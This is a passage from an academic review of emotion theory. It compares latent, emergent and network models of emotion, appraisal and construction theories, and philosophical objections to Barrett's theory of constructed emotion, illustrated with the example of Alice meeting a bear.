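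The second attraction of the emergent-variable model, its compatibility with low correlations, is weaker than it looks because the model is equally compatible with high ones. The model also doesn't explain the moderate coherence that researchers do find. Treating an emotion as the sum of distress and a fast heartbeat, for example, doesn't explain why the two occur together more often than by chance.

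### Where do the weights come from?

The emergent-variable model also has a technical problem, which is that its weights cannot be estimated from measurements of distress, heart rate and avoidance alone. The weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the example are invented. Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would fit the same measurements equally well, because the measurements do not include the total amount of fear.

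Researchers usually solve this by adding outcomes that the emotion should affect, such as how badly Alice sleeps that night and how long she stays away from the woods. They then choose the weights that make the sum best predict these outcomes. One outcome is enough to find the relative weights, but at least two are needed to separate ζ, the missing part of the emotion, from ordinary prediction error.

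This makes the weights depend on the outcomes. If distress predicts bad sleep and running predicts staying away, two researchers who pick different outcomes will get different compositions for fear. They also have to decide where fear ends. Staying away from the woods could be a consequence of Alice's fear or a late part of it, and the statistics can't determine which.

Barrett has a more fundamental objection to this kind of model, which she had used herself since 2000. By 2011 she thought it could illustrate emergence but not capture it. In a linear sum, each component adds the same amount whatever the others are doing, whereas a component's contribution to an emergent whole depends on how the system is organized. In her 2008 experiment with Lindquist, for example, the story about a frightened man reduced risk-taking only in students who already felt bad, while a linear sum would give it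 the same effect on everyone.

A researcher could handle that case by adding a term for the combination of story and feeling. But Barrett thinks such terms still don't describe the configurations from which emotions emerge, and she concluded that structural equation modelling, which includes both equations, had no mathematics for describing them. Her criticism of the equation is fair, but it leaves her own theory without a measurement model that data could contradict.

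### Components that cause one another

A simpler explanation for coherence might be that the components of an emotion affect one another. Alice's pounding heart may add to her distress, her distress may make the bear seem closer, and running will make her heart pound harder. *Toward an Integrative Psychometric Model of Emotions* (Lange et al., 2020) proposes a network model, in which an emotion is a system of such interacting components.

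They argue that a good model should identify distinct emotions, allow emotions to vary between people and within one person, and let components cause one another. Each requirement comes from one of the main families of theories. They argue that a network model meets all three, while the latent and emergent models do not. In a network, a distinct emotion could be a group of tightly linked components, and it could vary because the links differ in strength or because the episode starts at a different point in the network.

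Network researchers often draw a link between two components if they still correlate when the others are held constant. For the correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, the links would be about 0.45 between distress and heart rate, 0.33 between distress and avoidance, and 0.21 between heart rate and avoidance. A network with these links reproduces exactly the correlations that a hidden emotion would produce. To choose between the models, researchers need to change one component in an experiment and measure the others.

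*All Happy Emotions Are Alike but Every Unhappy Emotion Is Unhappy* explains that in a latent-variable model, the signs of an emotion don't affect the emotion itself, so making someone feel tenser should not change her anxiety. The table applies this to a drug whose only effect is to slow Alice's heart.

| | Latent | Emergent | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fear is | A hidden state behind the signs | A weighted sum of the components | The system of linked components |
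| Why distress and heart rate correlate | Fear affects both | The model gives no reason | They affect each other, directly or through other components |
| Effect of the drug on her fear | None | Lowers it, by definition | Depends on the links |
| Effect of the drug on her distress | None | The model doesn't say | May lower it |

If Alice's distress fell along with her heart rate, that would count against the simple latent-variable model and in favour of a network.

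Researchers have only begun to fit networks to whole emotional episodes. Livia Sacchi and a co-author did so in 2024, and they say few others have tried to model all the components together because the statistics are so complex. *Toward a Generative Model for Emotion Dynamics* (2025) starts from theories in which the environment, attention, emotions and action form a feedback loop. An emotion is one element of that loop, whereas Lange and colleagues treat it as the whole system. Networks are flexible enough to fit almost any set of correlations, so a network explains little until someone tests its individual links.

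### Which model does each theory imply?

Russell's theory combines two models. Barrett draws it with core affect as a hidden common cause of feelings, bodily responses, facial movements and tone of voice. Fear is a pattern that people pick out afterwards, like a constellation, rather than a cause of these components. Evidence of coherence, such as a correlation of 0.31 between faces and feelings, could therefore come from core affect and have nothing to do with fear or anger as such. To show otherwise, researchers would need to find that signs of fear correlate more strongly with each other than with signs of anger when the fear and anger are equally unpleasant and energized. The links between components that Russell added in 2009 also make his theory partly a network model.

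Barrett's conceptual act theory implies a nonlinear emergent model in which categorization is one of the components. Lindquist's theory implies the same, and its stronger versions also include language as a component.

The theory of constructed emotion is harder to classify. When Alice meets the bear, one set of predictions speeds up her heart, moves her legs and shapes what she feels. Within that episode, the predictions closely resemble a hidden common cause. Barrett denies that the same cause, with the same loadings, is at work in every case of fear. Suppose the loading for distress is always 0.8, but the loading for heart rate is 0.7 when Alice can run and −0.7 when she has to keep still. The correlation between distress and heart rate is then 0.56 in the first kind of situation and −0.56 in the second. A researcher who mixed equal numbers of both would find no correlation, even though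 distress and heart rate were closely connected every time. The theory therefore predicts low average coherence but high coherence within one kind of situation, and the second prediction is the one worth testing.

Cunningham's theory fits the emergent equation if the components are valence at different times. In the earlier example of relief, Alice's valence rose from −0.8 to −0.1. If we weight her present valence by 1 and her earlier valence by −1, the sum is 0.7, the size of the improvement. But attractors need feedback to hold a person in a state, and a network models feedback better than the equation does.

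### A missing symptom or a missing part

Suppose Alice faces the bear after taking the drug, and her distress and avoidance are as high as before but her heart rate is normal. In the latent-variable model, she is like a patient who has flu without a fever. A doctor might be less sure of the diagnosis, but the patient is no less ill. If distress and avoidance are good indicators of fear, a researcher can measure it without recording heart rate.

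In the emergent-variable model, Alice has lost part of her fear, which falls from 2.0 to 1.4 with the invented weights. Leaving out the heart monitor would be a mistake, like leaving income out of socioeconomic status, because the researcher would then be measuring something else. The equation has no error term for individual components, so it can't distinguish a broken monitor from a calm heart.

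How much a missing part matters depends on how the parts combine. In a sum, the other parts can make up for it, so enough distress would bring Alice's fear back to 2.0 with no change in her pulse. In a product, they can't. If fear is the strength of an unpleasant feeling multiplied by the strength of the concept of fear, there is no fear without the feeling, however strong the concept. Barrett's 2006 theory is closer to a product, since it requires both core affect and a concept, while Russell's rule of resemblance is closer to a sum. In a network, a missing component no longer influences the others, so losing a well-connected one could stop the whole episode, while losing an isolated one might hardly matter.

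## Do appraisal theories and construction theories really differ?

Appraisal theorists also think emotions are made of parts, and Alice's evaluation of the bear as dangerous is one of them. Russell, Barrett and Cunningham all allow that she evaluates the bear in some way. So the two families of theories may partly describe the same events in different words, and some theorists have tried to merge them. How much the two families disagree depends on which appraisal theory one considers.

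### Kinds of appraisal theory

Most appraisal theorists think that appraisals cause emotions. On this view, Alice is afraid because she judges that the bear threatens her and that she can't control it. Some, such as Richard Lazarus, also counted the appraisal as part of the emotion. Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, objects that a part can't easily cause the whole. She prefers to speak of an emotional episode, in which the appraisal comes early and causes the later parts.

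Other appraisal theorists make no claim about causes. When they say that fear includes an appraisal of danger, they mean that the situation seems dangerous to a frightened person. Barrett (2017), in *Categories and Their Role in the Science of Emotion*, illustrates the difference with novelty. In a causal theory, a process in Alice's mind detects novelty and makes the bear seem new to her. A descriptive theorist says only that the bear seems new to her, not what made it seem so.

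Causal theorists disagree about how appraisals lead to the rest of the episode. In what Moors calls discrete appraisal theory, which is close to basic emotion theory, Alice's separate judgments (the bear matters, it is bad for her, she can't control it) combine into an overall judgment of danger. That judgment triggers fear, with its typical facial expression, bodily changes and urge to flee.

In dimensional appraisal theory, each judgment affects Alice's response separately, rather than through an overall verdict. The more the bear matters to her, the stronger her urge to act. She is inclined to approach it if it helps her goals and to avoid it if it harms them, and how much control she has influences whether she tries to change the situation or adapts to it. These judgments can combine in endless ways, producing endless emotional states, most of which don't match any everyday emotion word.

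### Alice and the bear in Scherer's model

The Geneva psychologist Klaus Scherer developed a detailed dimensional theory, the component process model. In it, Alice runs a series of checks on the bear, and each result starts to change her body and her readiness to act while later checks are still under way. Brosch (2013), in *Comment*, gives timings for some of these checks, based on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. For Alice, the sequence would be roughly:

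1. About 100 milliseconds after the bear appears, her brain registers something new and unpleasant. This alone can make her turn towards it, slow her heart briefly and make her palms sweat.
2. By 400 to 450 milliseconds, she has evaluated the bear against her goals, which include getting home unhurt.
3. She evaluates whether she can cope, for example by backing away or making a noise.
4. She may compare what she is about to do with her own standards. This would matter more if she had a child with her.
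5. Signals from her changed body feed into further evaluations. Her feeling reflects all of this, and she may or may not think of it as fear.

The timings are evidence against the common complaint that appraisal is too slow to start an emotion. But they only show when the brain began to react differently to, say, new and familiar things, so they don't show that an appraisal caused the bodily response.

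The table compares this account with Russell's and with Barrett's later theory.

| | Scherer | Russell | Barrett, theory of constructed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What first changes Alice's body? | Early checks on the bear | Mostly core affect and what she is getting ready to do | Predictions about what she will need to do |
| Where does her sense of danger come from? | The checks | Appraisal, which her distress also influences | Her brain computes it while constructing her fear |
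| What does her concept of fear do? | It may label the feeling | It is the standard for what counts as fear, and lets her recognize it | It supplies the predictions |
| How closely do the components go together? | Closely, in a pattern that depends on the appraisals | Loosely | Closely within one kind of situation |

Scherer's appraisal theory and Russell's construction theory differ less than their terms suggest. Moors thinks that Russell's dimensions map easily onto appraisals. Pleasure corresponds to whether an event suits one's goals, and arousal to how much the event matters and how unexpected it is. Dominance, which Russell left off his map, corresponds to control. But an appraisal is about an event, such as meeting a bear, while core affect is a state of the person. Core affect can therefore occur without an appraisal, as when someone wakes up uneasy without having appraised anything.

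### The OCC model

The OCC model, which Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published in 1988, distinguishes emotions by the kind of situation a person thinks she is in. *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022) updated the model but kept a three-way division between events, responsibility for events, and objects. Fear is displeasure at the prospect of a bad event, and relief is pleasure when that event doesn't happen. Anger combines displeasure at an event with disapproval of whoever is responsible. If a ranger had lured the bear onto the path with food, Alice could be afraid of the bear and angry with the ranger.

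Clore and Ortony call their model of emotion an appraisal theory, but in a 2013 article and a 2015 chapter they also argued that it is compatible with psychological construction. Ortony and colleagues set out to specify emotions by describing situations, so the model doesn't require a set of judgments to occur first and trigger the rest of the emotion. Clore and Ortony think an emotion emerges when someone experiences a change in her feelings as being about, or due to, what is happening around her. Her heart rate and behaviour can differ from one case of fear to the next. Their view is close to Russell's idea of attributed affect, with a more detailed account of what the affect is about.

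The compatibility is real, but it does little to support construction theories. Moors points out in *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach* that a purely descriptive theory is compatible with several accounts of mechanism, including discrete and dimensional appraisal theory.

Brosch complains that writers on both sides pick convenient examples of appraisal theory. Those who want a sharp contrast with construction choose discrete theorists, and those who want to absorb appraisal theory into construction choose the OCC model. He says most appraisal theorists belong to neither group, because they believe appraisals cause emotions but don't believe in a fixed set of emotions.

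### Why does Alice's heart speed up?

Brosch thinks appraisal theory can fill a gap in construction theories. As he reads them, they say that a bodily change occurs for no specific reason and the person then categorizes it in light of the situation. He proposes that the change occurs because Alice quickly appraises the bear as relevant to her concerns. Her pounding heart is then informative, because it results from something that matters to her. Any later interpretation of her state, whether one calls it further appraisal or a conceptual act, can use that information.

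This is a good objection to Schachter and Singer, whose volunteers were aroused by an injection. It is weaker against Russell and Cunningham. In Russell's account, Alice perceives the bear as upsetting before her core affect changes, and in Cunningham's, a first pass of evaluation sets off the changes in her body. Brosch could fairly say that these are appraisals under other names. He and Cunningham had written together in 2012 about how people's needs, values and goals influence the amygdala's response.

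Barrett's 2006 theory is more open to this criticism, since it says much more about how people categorize core affect than about what changes it. Her later theory, published after Brosch wrote, proposes that Alice's heart speeds up because her brain predicts that she will need to run. Brosch also wrote that construction theorists put less emphasis on the usefulness of emotional responses. This is no longer true of Barrett, who now starts from the body's needs.

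### Moors's merger

Moors begins by noting that Russell and dimensional appraisal theorists both doubt that words like "fear" and "anger" name scientific kinds. Both arrange emotional episodes along dimensions instead.

Moors finds two real differences between dimensional appraisal theories and Russell's construction theory. Dimensional appraisal theorists think the components of an episode are closely linked, because appraisal drives the others, whereas Russell thinks they are only loosely linked. Dimensional appraisal theorists also think emotional episodes form a distinct group, though one with blurred edges, because more is at stake in them. Dropping the soap in the shower leads to an evaluation and an urge to act, as losing a friend does, but it matters much less. For Russell, as Moors reads him, emotion is more like air, which Aristotle thought was a basic material. It turned out to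 be a mixture, and scientists went on to study the gases in it.

Moors agrees with appraisal theorists about the close links and with Russell about the group. But she rejects the mechanism that appraisal theorists propose and replaces it, using an example of two street fighters to explain why. One notices that she is stronger than her opponent, and the other notices an escape route. Both appraise the encounter as unwelcome, unexpected and easy to control. A typical appraisal theory links that pattern to an urge to fight, so it predicts this urge in both. Moors expects the fighter who notices the escape route to have an urge to flee from the start.

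In Moors's account, people compare the actions open to them by how good the outcomes would be and how likely each action is to produce them. If the second fighter cares only about getting away unhurt, and has a 90% chance of that if she runs and a 50% chance if she fights, she will want to run. Moors thinks this comparison can be fast and unconscious, so it needn't feel like a decision.

Moors's theory is closer to a new theory than to a blend of the old ones. It gives up both Russell's loose links and the appraisal theorists' fixed connections between judgments and urges. Moors accepts that some readers may not consider it a theory of emotion.

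### How Barrett and Russell responded

In a commentary published with Moors's article in *Psychological Inquiry*, Barrett welcomes the doubts about emotion categories but objects to grouping Russell with dimensional appraisal theorists. She accuses those theorists of essentialism, the belief that the members of a category share a hidden cause that makes them what they are. She grants that they no longer expect each emotion to have its own bodily fingerprint. But she says they still trace each emotion to a particular configuration of appraisals, and each appraisal to its own mechanism, such as one that makes things seem novel.

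Dimensional theories, as Moors describes them, don't assign each emotion its own configuration of appraisals. They also don't need a dedicated detector for each appraisal, though Barrett's criticism of theories that do have one is fair. Moors allows that a person can reach the same appraisal by following a rule or by association. Brosch suggests that the brain may check events against goals using an area that also detects conflicts in non-emotional tasks.

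Barrett also objects that the brain is always predicting, so a chain from stimulus to response misdescribes it. Moors replied that by "stimulus" she also means what an event means to a person, and that this should settle the concern. This doesn't fully answer Barrett, whose objection is largely about order. In her theory, Alice's brain starts preparing actions before it has finished working out what the bear means. But the two theories are closer than this exchange suggests, since choosing an action by its likely outcome requires predicting that outcome.

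Russell discussed the merger with Moors before she wrote the article and commented on a draft. His published response is titled "Impressive new theory and theorist". In her reply, Moors takes up two of his points, neither of which is an objection to combining the theories. She clarifies that by "action tendency" she means an inclination to act, not a statistical trend. Russell also wanted the theory to cover facial expressions. She answers that these are behaviour like any other, and that someone may frown instead of hitting out because a frown can change the other person's mind with fewer drawbacks.

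### Does appraisal come before categorization?

In Russell's account, Alice can judge the danger before she recognizes that she is afraid, so he and the appraisal theorists have little to disagree about here. The appraisal theorists' dispute with Barrett is partly about terminology. Moors regards "appraisal" and "categorization" as interchangeable names for processes that take in information and produce a representation, and the important differences are in those inputs and outputs. If Alice's brain treats the bear as something to run from, Scherer would call this appraisal and Barrett would call it categorization.

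In an experiment by Roland Neumann, a preliminary task influenced whether people felt guilt or anger. Russell treats the result as evidence about attribution, while Moors lists the study among experiments that manipulate appraisals. The result doesn't support one description over the other.

The theories also disagree about the order in which the brain evaluates events. Scherer's model puts the checks in a fixed order, with novelty before goals, while Barrett's theory suggests that the order depends on what the brain is prepared for. Researchers could test this by showing people photographs of faces, some of which they have seen before, and putting a red frame around those that win them money. The frame is easy to spot, while telling old faces from new ones takes longer. If the order is fixed, the brain should still distinguish new from old before it distinguishes winning from losing. If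 the order depends on preparation, the brain could distinguish winning from losing first. That result would count against Scherer's sequence but not against appraisal theories that don't require a fixed order.

### Do emotion concepts do any work?

Barrett and the appraisal theorists disagree about the facts here too. In dimensional appraisal theory, Alice's judgments can produce her distress and flight without help from a concept of fear, whereas in Barrett's theory the concept helps produce them.

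The 2008 experiment by Lindquist and Barrett fits both views. Students who felt bad took fewer risks if they had told a story about a frightened man. Lindquist and Barrett attribute this to the concept of fear. An appraisal theorist could say that the story made the world seem more dangerous, and Moors could say that it made the downsides of risky activities seem greater. Moors sees the same ambiguity in a study by Nelissen and colleagues, in which people behaved less helpfully after a procedure meant to induce fear than after one meant to induce guilt.

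A better experiment would add a story about danger in which nobody is afraid, such as an engineer calmly describing an unsafe bridge. The researchers would also measure how dangerous and controllable the world seemed to the students. If both stories reduced risk-taking equally, the concept of fear would probably add nothing to the judgment of danger. If the story about the frightened man had a larger effect even when the world seemed equally dangerous, that would support Barrett. The researchers would have to check whether the engineer's story brought fear to mind anyway.

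Moors gives emotion concepts some influence. Someone who thinks of her shouting as anger may expect other people to excuse it, and so be more willing to shout. But Moors says this is an effect of her belief about anger, not of anger itself. Similarly, if a woman jumps out of a window because she believes she has supernatural powers, it is the belief that makes her jump. Barrett could reject the comparison, because in her theory the concept helps to create the anger. Whether to call distress and flight "fear" when the concept of fear is absent is a dispute about wording.

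### Does language divide the two families?

Appraisal theorists accept that words can change an emotion. In Brosch's example, a bad restaurant review can put someone off a dish she has never tasted. They deny only that every appraisal needs words. Russell agrees, and so does Barrett in her later theory. Lindquist's claim that language is necessary for emotion creates a factual dispute, which studying people who have lost a word but kept the concept could help settle. But her claim conflicts with Russell's view as much as with Scherer's.

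### Does each emotion have a typical profile?

Discrete appraisal theorists say that each emotion has a typical profile of appraisals. Moors describes the evidence as mixed and cites Peter Kuppens and colleagues, whose work has led some researchers to conclude that no pattern of appraisals is necessary and sufficient for a particular emotion. Dimensional appraisal theorists reject typical profiles, as construction theorists do, so appraisal theorists are themselves divided on this question.

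Some of the disagreement comes from how people count emotions. Barrett says happiness can be unpleasant, as when you have good news and can't reach the friend you want to tell. A defender of the OCC model could say you are happy about the news and frustrated that you can't reach your friend. Both describe the same experience but differ over whether it is one emotion or two.

The factual dispute is about smaller regularities. Dimensional theorists expect people to furrow their brows when something blocks their goals, whether they are angry, sad or just concentrating hard. They also expect the same appraisals to produce the same urge, whereas Moors and Barrett both expect the urge to depend on what the person can usefully do.

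Experimenters could use the street fight to decide this by giving one group greater strength and another an escape route, while making sure that both felt equally in control. Moors suggests measuring the earliest urges, for example by stimulating the brain magnetically and recording how the muscles respond. The fixed link would be supported if both groups first prepared to fight, and Moors and Barrett would be supported if those with an escape route prepared to flee. Michael McCloskey and colleagues found in 2005 that giving people a way out reduced retaliation, which fits the second prediction. But they measured open aggression, so people could have had an urge to fight and suppressed it.

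Moors (2022) presents her goal-directed theory in *Response Evaluation Theories*, and *Emotion Review* published a debate about it in April 2026. *Kinds of Goal-Directed Processes and Kinds of Values* (2026) explains that her position is now eliminativist. She sees no solid difference in mechanism between emotional behaviour and other behaviour people use to get what they want, so she concludes that scientists can do without the concept of emotion.

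Scarantino disagrees in *Moors' Eliminativism Cross-Examined* (2026). He argues that her theory can't explain why emotions sometimes leave people unable to decide what to do, or why they persist against a person's better judgment, as when Alice fears a spider she knows is harmless. Moors had answered similar worries in 2017 by saying that seemingly irrational behaviour may serve a goal that people don't like to admit to. For instance, a fight that ruins a friendship might protect someone's status. This is often plausible, but a theorist who can always add another goal can explain any behaviour.

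In her *Author Reply* (2026), Moors maintains that goal-directed cycles explain most of what people call emotions. A fair test would keep the spider the same and change what moving away achieves, for example by putting the spider behind glass. If Alice's urge to back away is just as strong when she knows that backing away gains her nothing, the urge probably comes from a fixed link to the spider. The test would need to use something that frightens her, because Moors's critics could otherwise say that the behaviour was never emotional.

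## Objections to the theory of constructed emotion

Moors's critics complain that her theory can't account for things everyone knows about emotions. The philosopher Charlie Kurth, in *Are Emotions Psychological Constructions?* (2018), makes a similar complaint about construction theories, partly because construction theorists use this kind of argument themselves. People sometimes report fear when the central part of the amygdala is inactive, and deny it when that part is active. Theorists who tie fear to a biological mechanism can respond by narrowing the meaning of "fear", but construction theorists then object that this is no longer what people ordinarily mean by the word. Kurth accepts ordinary usage as the standard and argues that construction theories don't meet it either.

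He prefers theories based on affect programs, which are dedicated mechanisms like those in basic emotion theory.

### Four theses, three theories

Kurth attributes four theses to construction theorists:

1. Each type of emotion consists in projecting a particular everyday concept, such as fear, onto a felt change in affect.
2. Each instance of emotion is an act of labelling a conscious feeling with such a concept, usually without deliberation.
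3. No single circuit or mechanism produces the feelings that people label with a given concept.
4. Labelling a feeling affects what the person then thinks and does, and how her body responds.

He names Barrett, Russell and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux as holding this view, but the theses don't fit everyone equally well.

| Thesis | Russell | Conceptual act theory | Theory of constructed emotion |
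|---|---|---|---|
| An emotion is a concept projected onto felt affect | No, the concept is the standard for what counts as fear | Roughly | No, the brain computes affect while it categorizes |
| An instance is the labelling of a conscious feeling | Only when people notice their own emotions | Roughly, though nobody has to name the feeling | No, categorization starts before the signals arrive |
| No single mechanism for each emotion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
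| Labelling affects what follows | Yes, mainly through regulation | Yes | Yes, but categorization shapes the response from the start |

Kurth's theses describe Barrett's 2006 paper best. By 2014, she was already describing emotions as emerging when people link bodily sensations to a situation, which is broader than labelling a feeling. Kurth cites her 2017 book as an example of the view he criticizes, but his first two theses conflict with her later theory.

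### Fear that nobody notices

Kurth gives examples of people who are afraid without knowing it. Someone may realize only after a narrow escape that she was afraid. A writer called Bill won't discuss his unfinished book because he is afraid of criticism, but he believes the reason is that it isn't ready. If an emotion is a labelled conscious feeling, Bill isn't afraid, so fear can't explain his silence. LeDoux accepts that there are no unconscious emotions and calls the idea of them "oxymoronic".

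Kurth also cites experiments by Winkielman and colleagues, who showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. People drank more of an unfamiliar beverage after the happy faces and less after the angry ones, but denied feeling any emotion. Kurth thinks this behaviour fits the ordinary understanding of happiness and anger. But a slight change in how good or bad things seemed would explain it just as well, and the paper's own title refers to "unconscious affective reactions". A better test would compare angry faces with frightened ones, again shown too briefly to notice. If these led to different behaviour, a change in how good or bad things seemed couldn't be the whole explanation.

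Russell can easily accept that Bill is afraid, because on his theory an episode can count as fear even if no one notices it. Barrett, in *Functionalism Cannot Save the Classical View of Emotion*, says that people can have emotions without awareness but not without consciousness. Someone in a coma has no emotions, but a person who is awake can have one she can't report. The emotion may affect how the world seems to her instead of appearing as a feeling. Bill, for example, might find every question about his book intrusive without noticing anything about himself. This is a good reply to Kurth, but LeDoux couldn't use it.

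### The wrong coffee

In his best-known example, Kurth orders a decaffeinated coffee to drink while he reads about Donald Trump's foreign policy. The barista gives him regular coffee by mistake, and he reads with jittery attention. If the barista remarks that the article seems to be making him uneasy, he may agree, and on the labelling account he is then afraid, but if the barista apologizes for the mix-up, he may agree that the caffeine has made him hyperactive, and then he isn't afraid. Kurth accepts that emotions depend on context, but he thinks a chance remark shouldn't have this much influence.

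Barrett's later theory implies that the remark could frighten Kurth, which is not mysterious. It doesn't imply that the remark could settle what he had been feeling all along, which would be very odd. His brain has been categorizing his situation since before he drank the coffee, and the remark is one more piece of evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear had a probability of 0.2 and that the remark is twice as likely if he is afraid as if he isn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of fear rises to about 0.33, so hyperactivity remains the better explanation. The remark could still make fear the better explanation if the two had been almost equally probable.

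The theory implies that coffee could make someone afraid if his brain treated the jitters as a sign of danger. Kurth finds this odd, but a fear that began with caffeine could still make the news the person was reading seem more threatening and make him want to stop.

Kurth adds that if we replace hyperactivity with a worried mood, the barista's choice of words could turn a mood into an emotion. Russell can readily answer this because he distinguishes a mood from an attributed affect by whether the person attributes the feeling to an object. Kurth reads Barrett as willing to accept that the difference depends on categorization, which departs from the usual view that moods and emotions are different kinds of state.

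### Nervous speakers and angry voters

If labelling a feeling changes behaviour, misleading people about its cause should change their behaviour too. In one type of experiment, researchers tell nervous speakers that a pill they have taken will make them uneasy. Olson found in 1988 that this reduced stuttering and other signs of anxiety, but two other teams found no effect. Even the positive results are hard to interpret, because thinking about a pill may distract speakers from their audience.

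These experiments test Schachter and Singer's theory more directly than Barrett's. Schachter and Singer's volunteers were looking for an explanation of their arousal, whereas Barrett thinks categorization is usually automatic. A speaker could believe what she was told about the pill while her brain still treated the audience as a threat. This defence is reasonable, but a theorist who uses it can't count the successful experiments as support without explaining why the belief made a difference in them.

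The voter studies raise a different problem. Participants read a fake news story designed to make them angry or anxious about a political issue. They could then follow links to information on both sides, and they reported how the story had made them feel. The researchers expected angry people to look for support for their own position and anxious people to search more openly. This happened when the story was about affirmative action or economic policy, but when it was about immigration, people who reported anxiety behaved just like those who reported anger.

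Kurth suggests that the immigration story provoked both anger and anxiety, and that anger, being more powerful, determined what people did. Because the two emotions feel similar, some participants reported anger and others anxiety. He thinks construction theorists can't give this explanation, since they hold that the label determines the emotion.

Barrett distinguishes using a concept from being able to describe it, so a voter's brain could construct anger, and that anger could shape her behaviour, even though she writes "anxious" on a questionnaire. Barrett also denies that each emotion has one typical pattern of behaviour. Kurth can fairly point out that Barrett wrote in 2009 that someone who categorizes her state as anger or fear will "behave accordingly". The voter studies don't refute Barrett's later theory, but they can't support it either unless she says what anger about immigration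 should make people do.

### What kind of thing is an emotion?

Pober (2018), in *What Emotions Really Are (In the Theory of Constructed Emotions)*, accepts most of Barrett's theory and tries to repair the rest. He focuses on her claim that emotions are like what the philosopher John Searle calls social objects. For example, a plant becomes a weed when people who share the concept of weeds treat it as one, and Barrett thinks a change in the body becomes anger in a similar way.

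Pober imagines a patient, Portnoy, who tells his therapist that he was afraid, while she thinks he was angry. If perceivers create emotions, Portnoy is afraid from his own point of view and angry from hers, and neither of them is mistaken. With enough perceivers, he could have every emotion at once. Pober proposes that the therapist only attributes anger to Portnoy, which creates a new mental state in her but no emotion in him.

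It also seems that Portnoy can't be wrong about whether he is angry, because categorizing himself as angry makes him angry. Yet people do shout, red-faced, that they aren't angry. Pober compares such cases to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. Similarly, categorization makes it seem to Portnoy that he is angry, but he can refuse to believe it. Barrett's distinction between having an emotion and being aware of it has much the same effect, so her theory may not need Pober's repair.

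The last objection concerns Pober's dog, who hides under his desk and trembles when she hears fireworks. If she has no concept of fear, then on Barrett's view she is afraid only from Pober's perspective. Pober proposes that mammals are born with concepts of basic emotions such as fear and anger. These innate concepts don't come with a fixed feeling or set of actions, and different cultures can connect them to different ideas. For example, he cites research finding that Russian speakers associate sadness with physical agony and Americans with loss.

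Treating fear and anger as innate concepts would be a much larger change to Barrett's theory, and would bring it much closer to the one it is meant to replace. Barrett and Lida deny that humans share a universal set of emotion categories, and think that people share the process of building categories.

Pober then asks whether an emotion is more like being an uncle or being gold. He is an uncle because his brother has a son, which is a fact outside his own body, whereas gold is gold because of something inside it, the 79 protons in each atom. He argues that if nobody can create an emotion in someone else, emotions are like gold in this respect. Alice may have learned her concept of fear from other people, but her fear is a process in her brain. Similarly, a glass is fragile because of its structure, even though a factory gave it that structure.

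He concludes that emotion in general is a natural kind, a group whose members share many properties because the same mechanism produces them. For emotion, that mechanism is categorization focused on affect. This view would let Barrett say that emotions have something in common without saying that all instances of fear do. But Barrett and Lida no longer think that emotions come from categorizing affect, so they would need another way to distinguish emotions from the other things the brain constructs. They still hold that emotions exist only from the perspective of a brain that can categorize.

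### Are emotion concepts more like "money" or "citrus"?

Birch (2024) argues in *Emotionless Animals?* that the theory's trouble with animals comes from Barrett's notion of a concept. Someone may be afraid when a bear chases her, when she is about to perform stand-up comedy, or when she sees an email headed "Your job application". These situations look and sound nothing alike, and they call for different actions. In Birch's reading of Barrett, we group them as fear because of their role in our social lives, including which responses people consider appropriate. The concept of money is similar, since a coin, a plastic card and a number on a screen have little in common physically.

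If fear requires a concept this abstract, other animals probably don't feel fear. Bees can learn to respond to whether things are the same or different, but Birch doubts that even great apes grasp the kind of social norms he thinks these concepts involve. He also finds it implausible that a mouse's fear depends on such an ability.

Birch rejects the reply that a mouse is afraid from a human point of view. Suppose a camera records a mouse startling, and years later a scientist watches the recording and sees fear. On this view, her seeing fear makes it true that the mouse was afraid from her perspective. If she had never watched it, this would not have been true, though the mouse would have felt and done exactly the same things.

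Birch instead models emotion concepts on concepts of smells. Trained perfumers seem to smell things differently from novices, so concepts can affect the experience. But instances of a citrus smell also share a sensory similarity, even though several different mixtures of molecules may produce it. Fear might likewise correspond to several alternative patterns in the brain and body. Animals could learn to group these patterns without understanding social norms, although a dog's categories might not match ours.

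Barrett and Lida call scent an abstract category too, because different chemicals can bind to the same receptors and serve the same function. This weakens the contrast between "money" and "citrus". They also say that instances of an emotion mainly share goals, threat and other features that the brain computes, so emotion concepts in their theory may depend less on social norms than Birch suggests. But citrus smells still share receptors in the nose, and it is an open question whether instances of fear share anything comparable.

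Birch accepts that nobody has found the patterns. Also, if the list of alternatives can be as long as necessary, any group of events may share a pattern. Researchers could guard against this by training a program to recognize some kinds of fear, such as fear of animals and fear of heights, from signals in the brain and body. If the program could then recognize a kind absent from its training data, such as stage fright, and distinguish it from equally unpleasant anger, Birch's version would have real support.

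Making only the simpler claim that animals feel good or bad may not avoid the problem. Birch notes that Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, doubts whether valence is any less constructed than emotion. In Barrett's later theory, valence is also constructed.

### Can we define fear by what it does?

In 2017, the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and Barrett published opposing accounts of emotion and replied to each other. Adolphs defined emotions as "functional biological states", according to *Disgust as a primary emotional system and its clinical relevance*. He distinguished these states from feelings, concepts of emotion, knowledge of emotion words, expressions, and the emotions people attribute to others. By his definition, a rat can be in a state of fear without having a concept of fear.

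*Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* argues that a state of fear can be separated from concepts and experiences of fear. It cites the case of S.M., a patient whose amygdala is destroyed on both sides. She didn't learn to fear things in conditioning experiments, and she handled snakes and spiders.

Barrett replies that scientists infer functions. They can observe that widened eyes expand peripheral vision, but the claim that eyes widen in order to detect threats is an interpretation. Scientists who shock a rat and measure how long it freezes are studying fear only if they have already decided that shocks cause fear and that fear causes freezing. An emotion can also have several functions. Anger can help someone remove an obstacle, win a competition or appear powerful.

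Barrett also argues that many of the features Adolphs uses to identify emotions are not unique to emotions. For example, he says that emotions can outlast whatever set them off, and she answers that any brain state can persist.

Some of these points are better than others. Scientists have to start with some definition, as Barrett does when she limits emotions to what a categorizing brain constructs. A feature can also help to identify emotions without being unique to them, just as a cough and a fever together can suggest flu although each has other causes. Barrett also relies on functions, because she groups instances of an emotion by the similar purpose they serve in a situation. Her objection is stronger against the claim that fear has the same function everywhere, or that researchers can infer that function directly from an animal's behaviour.

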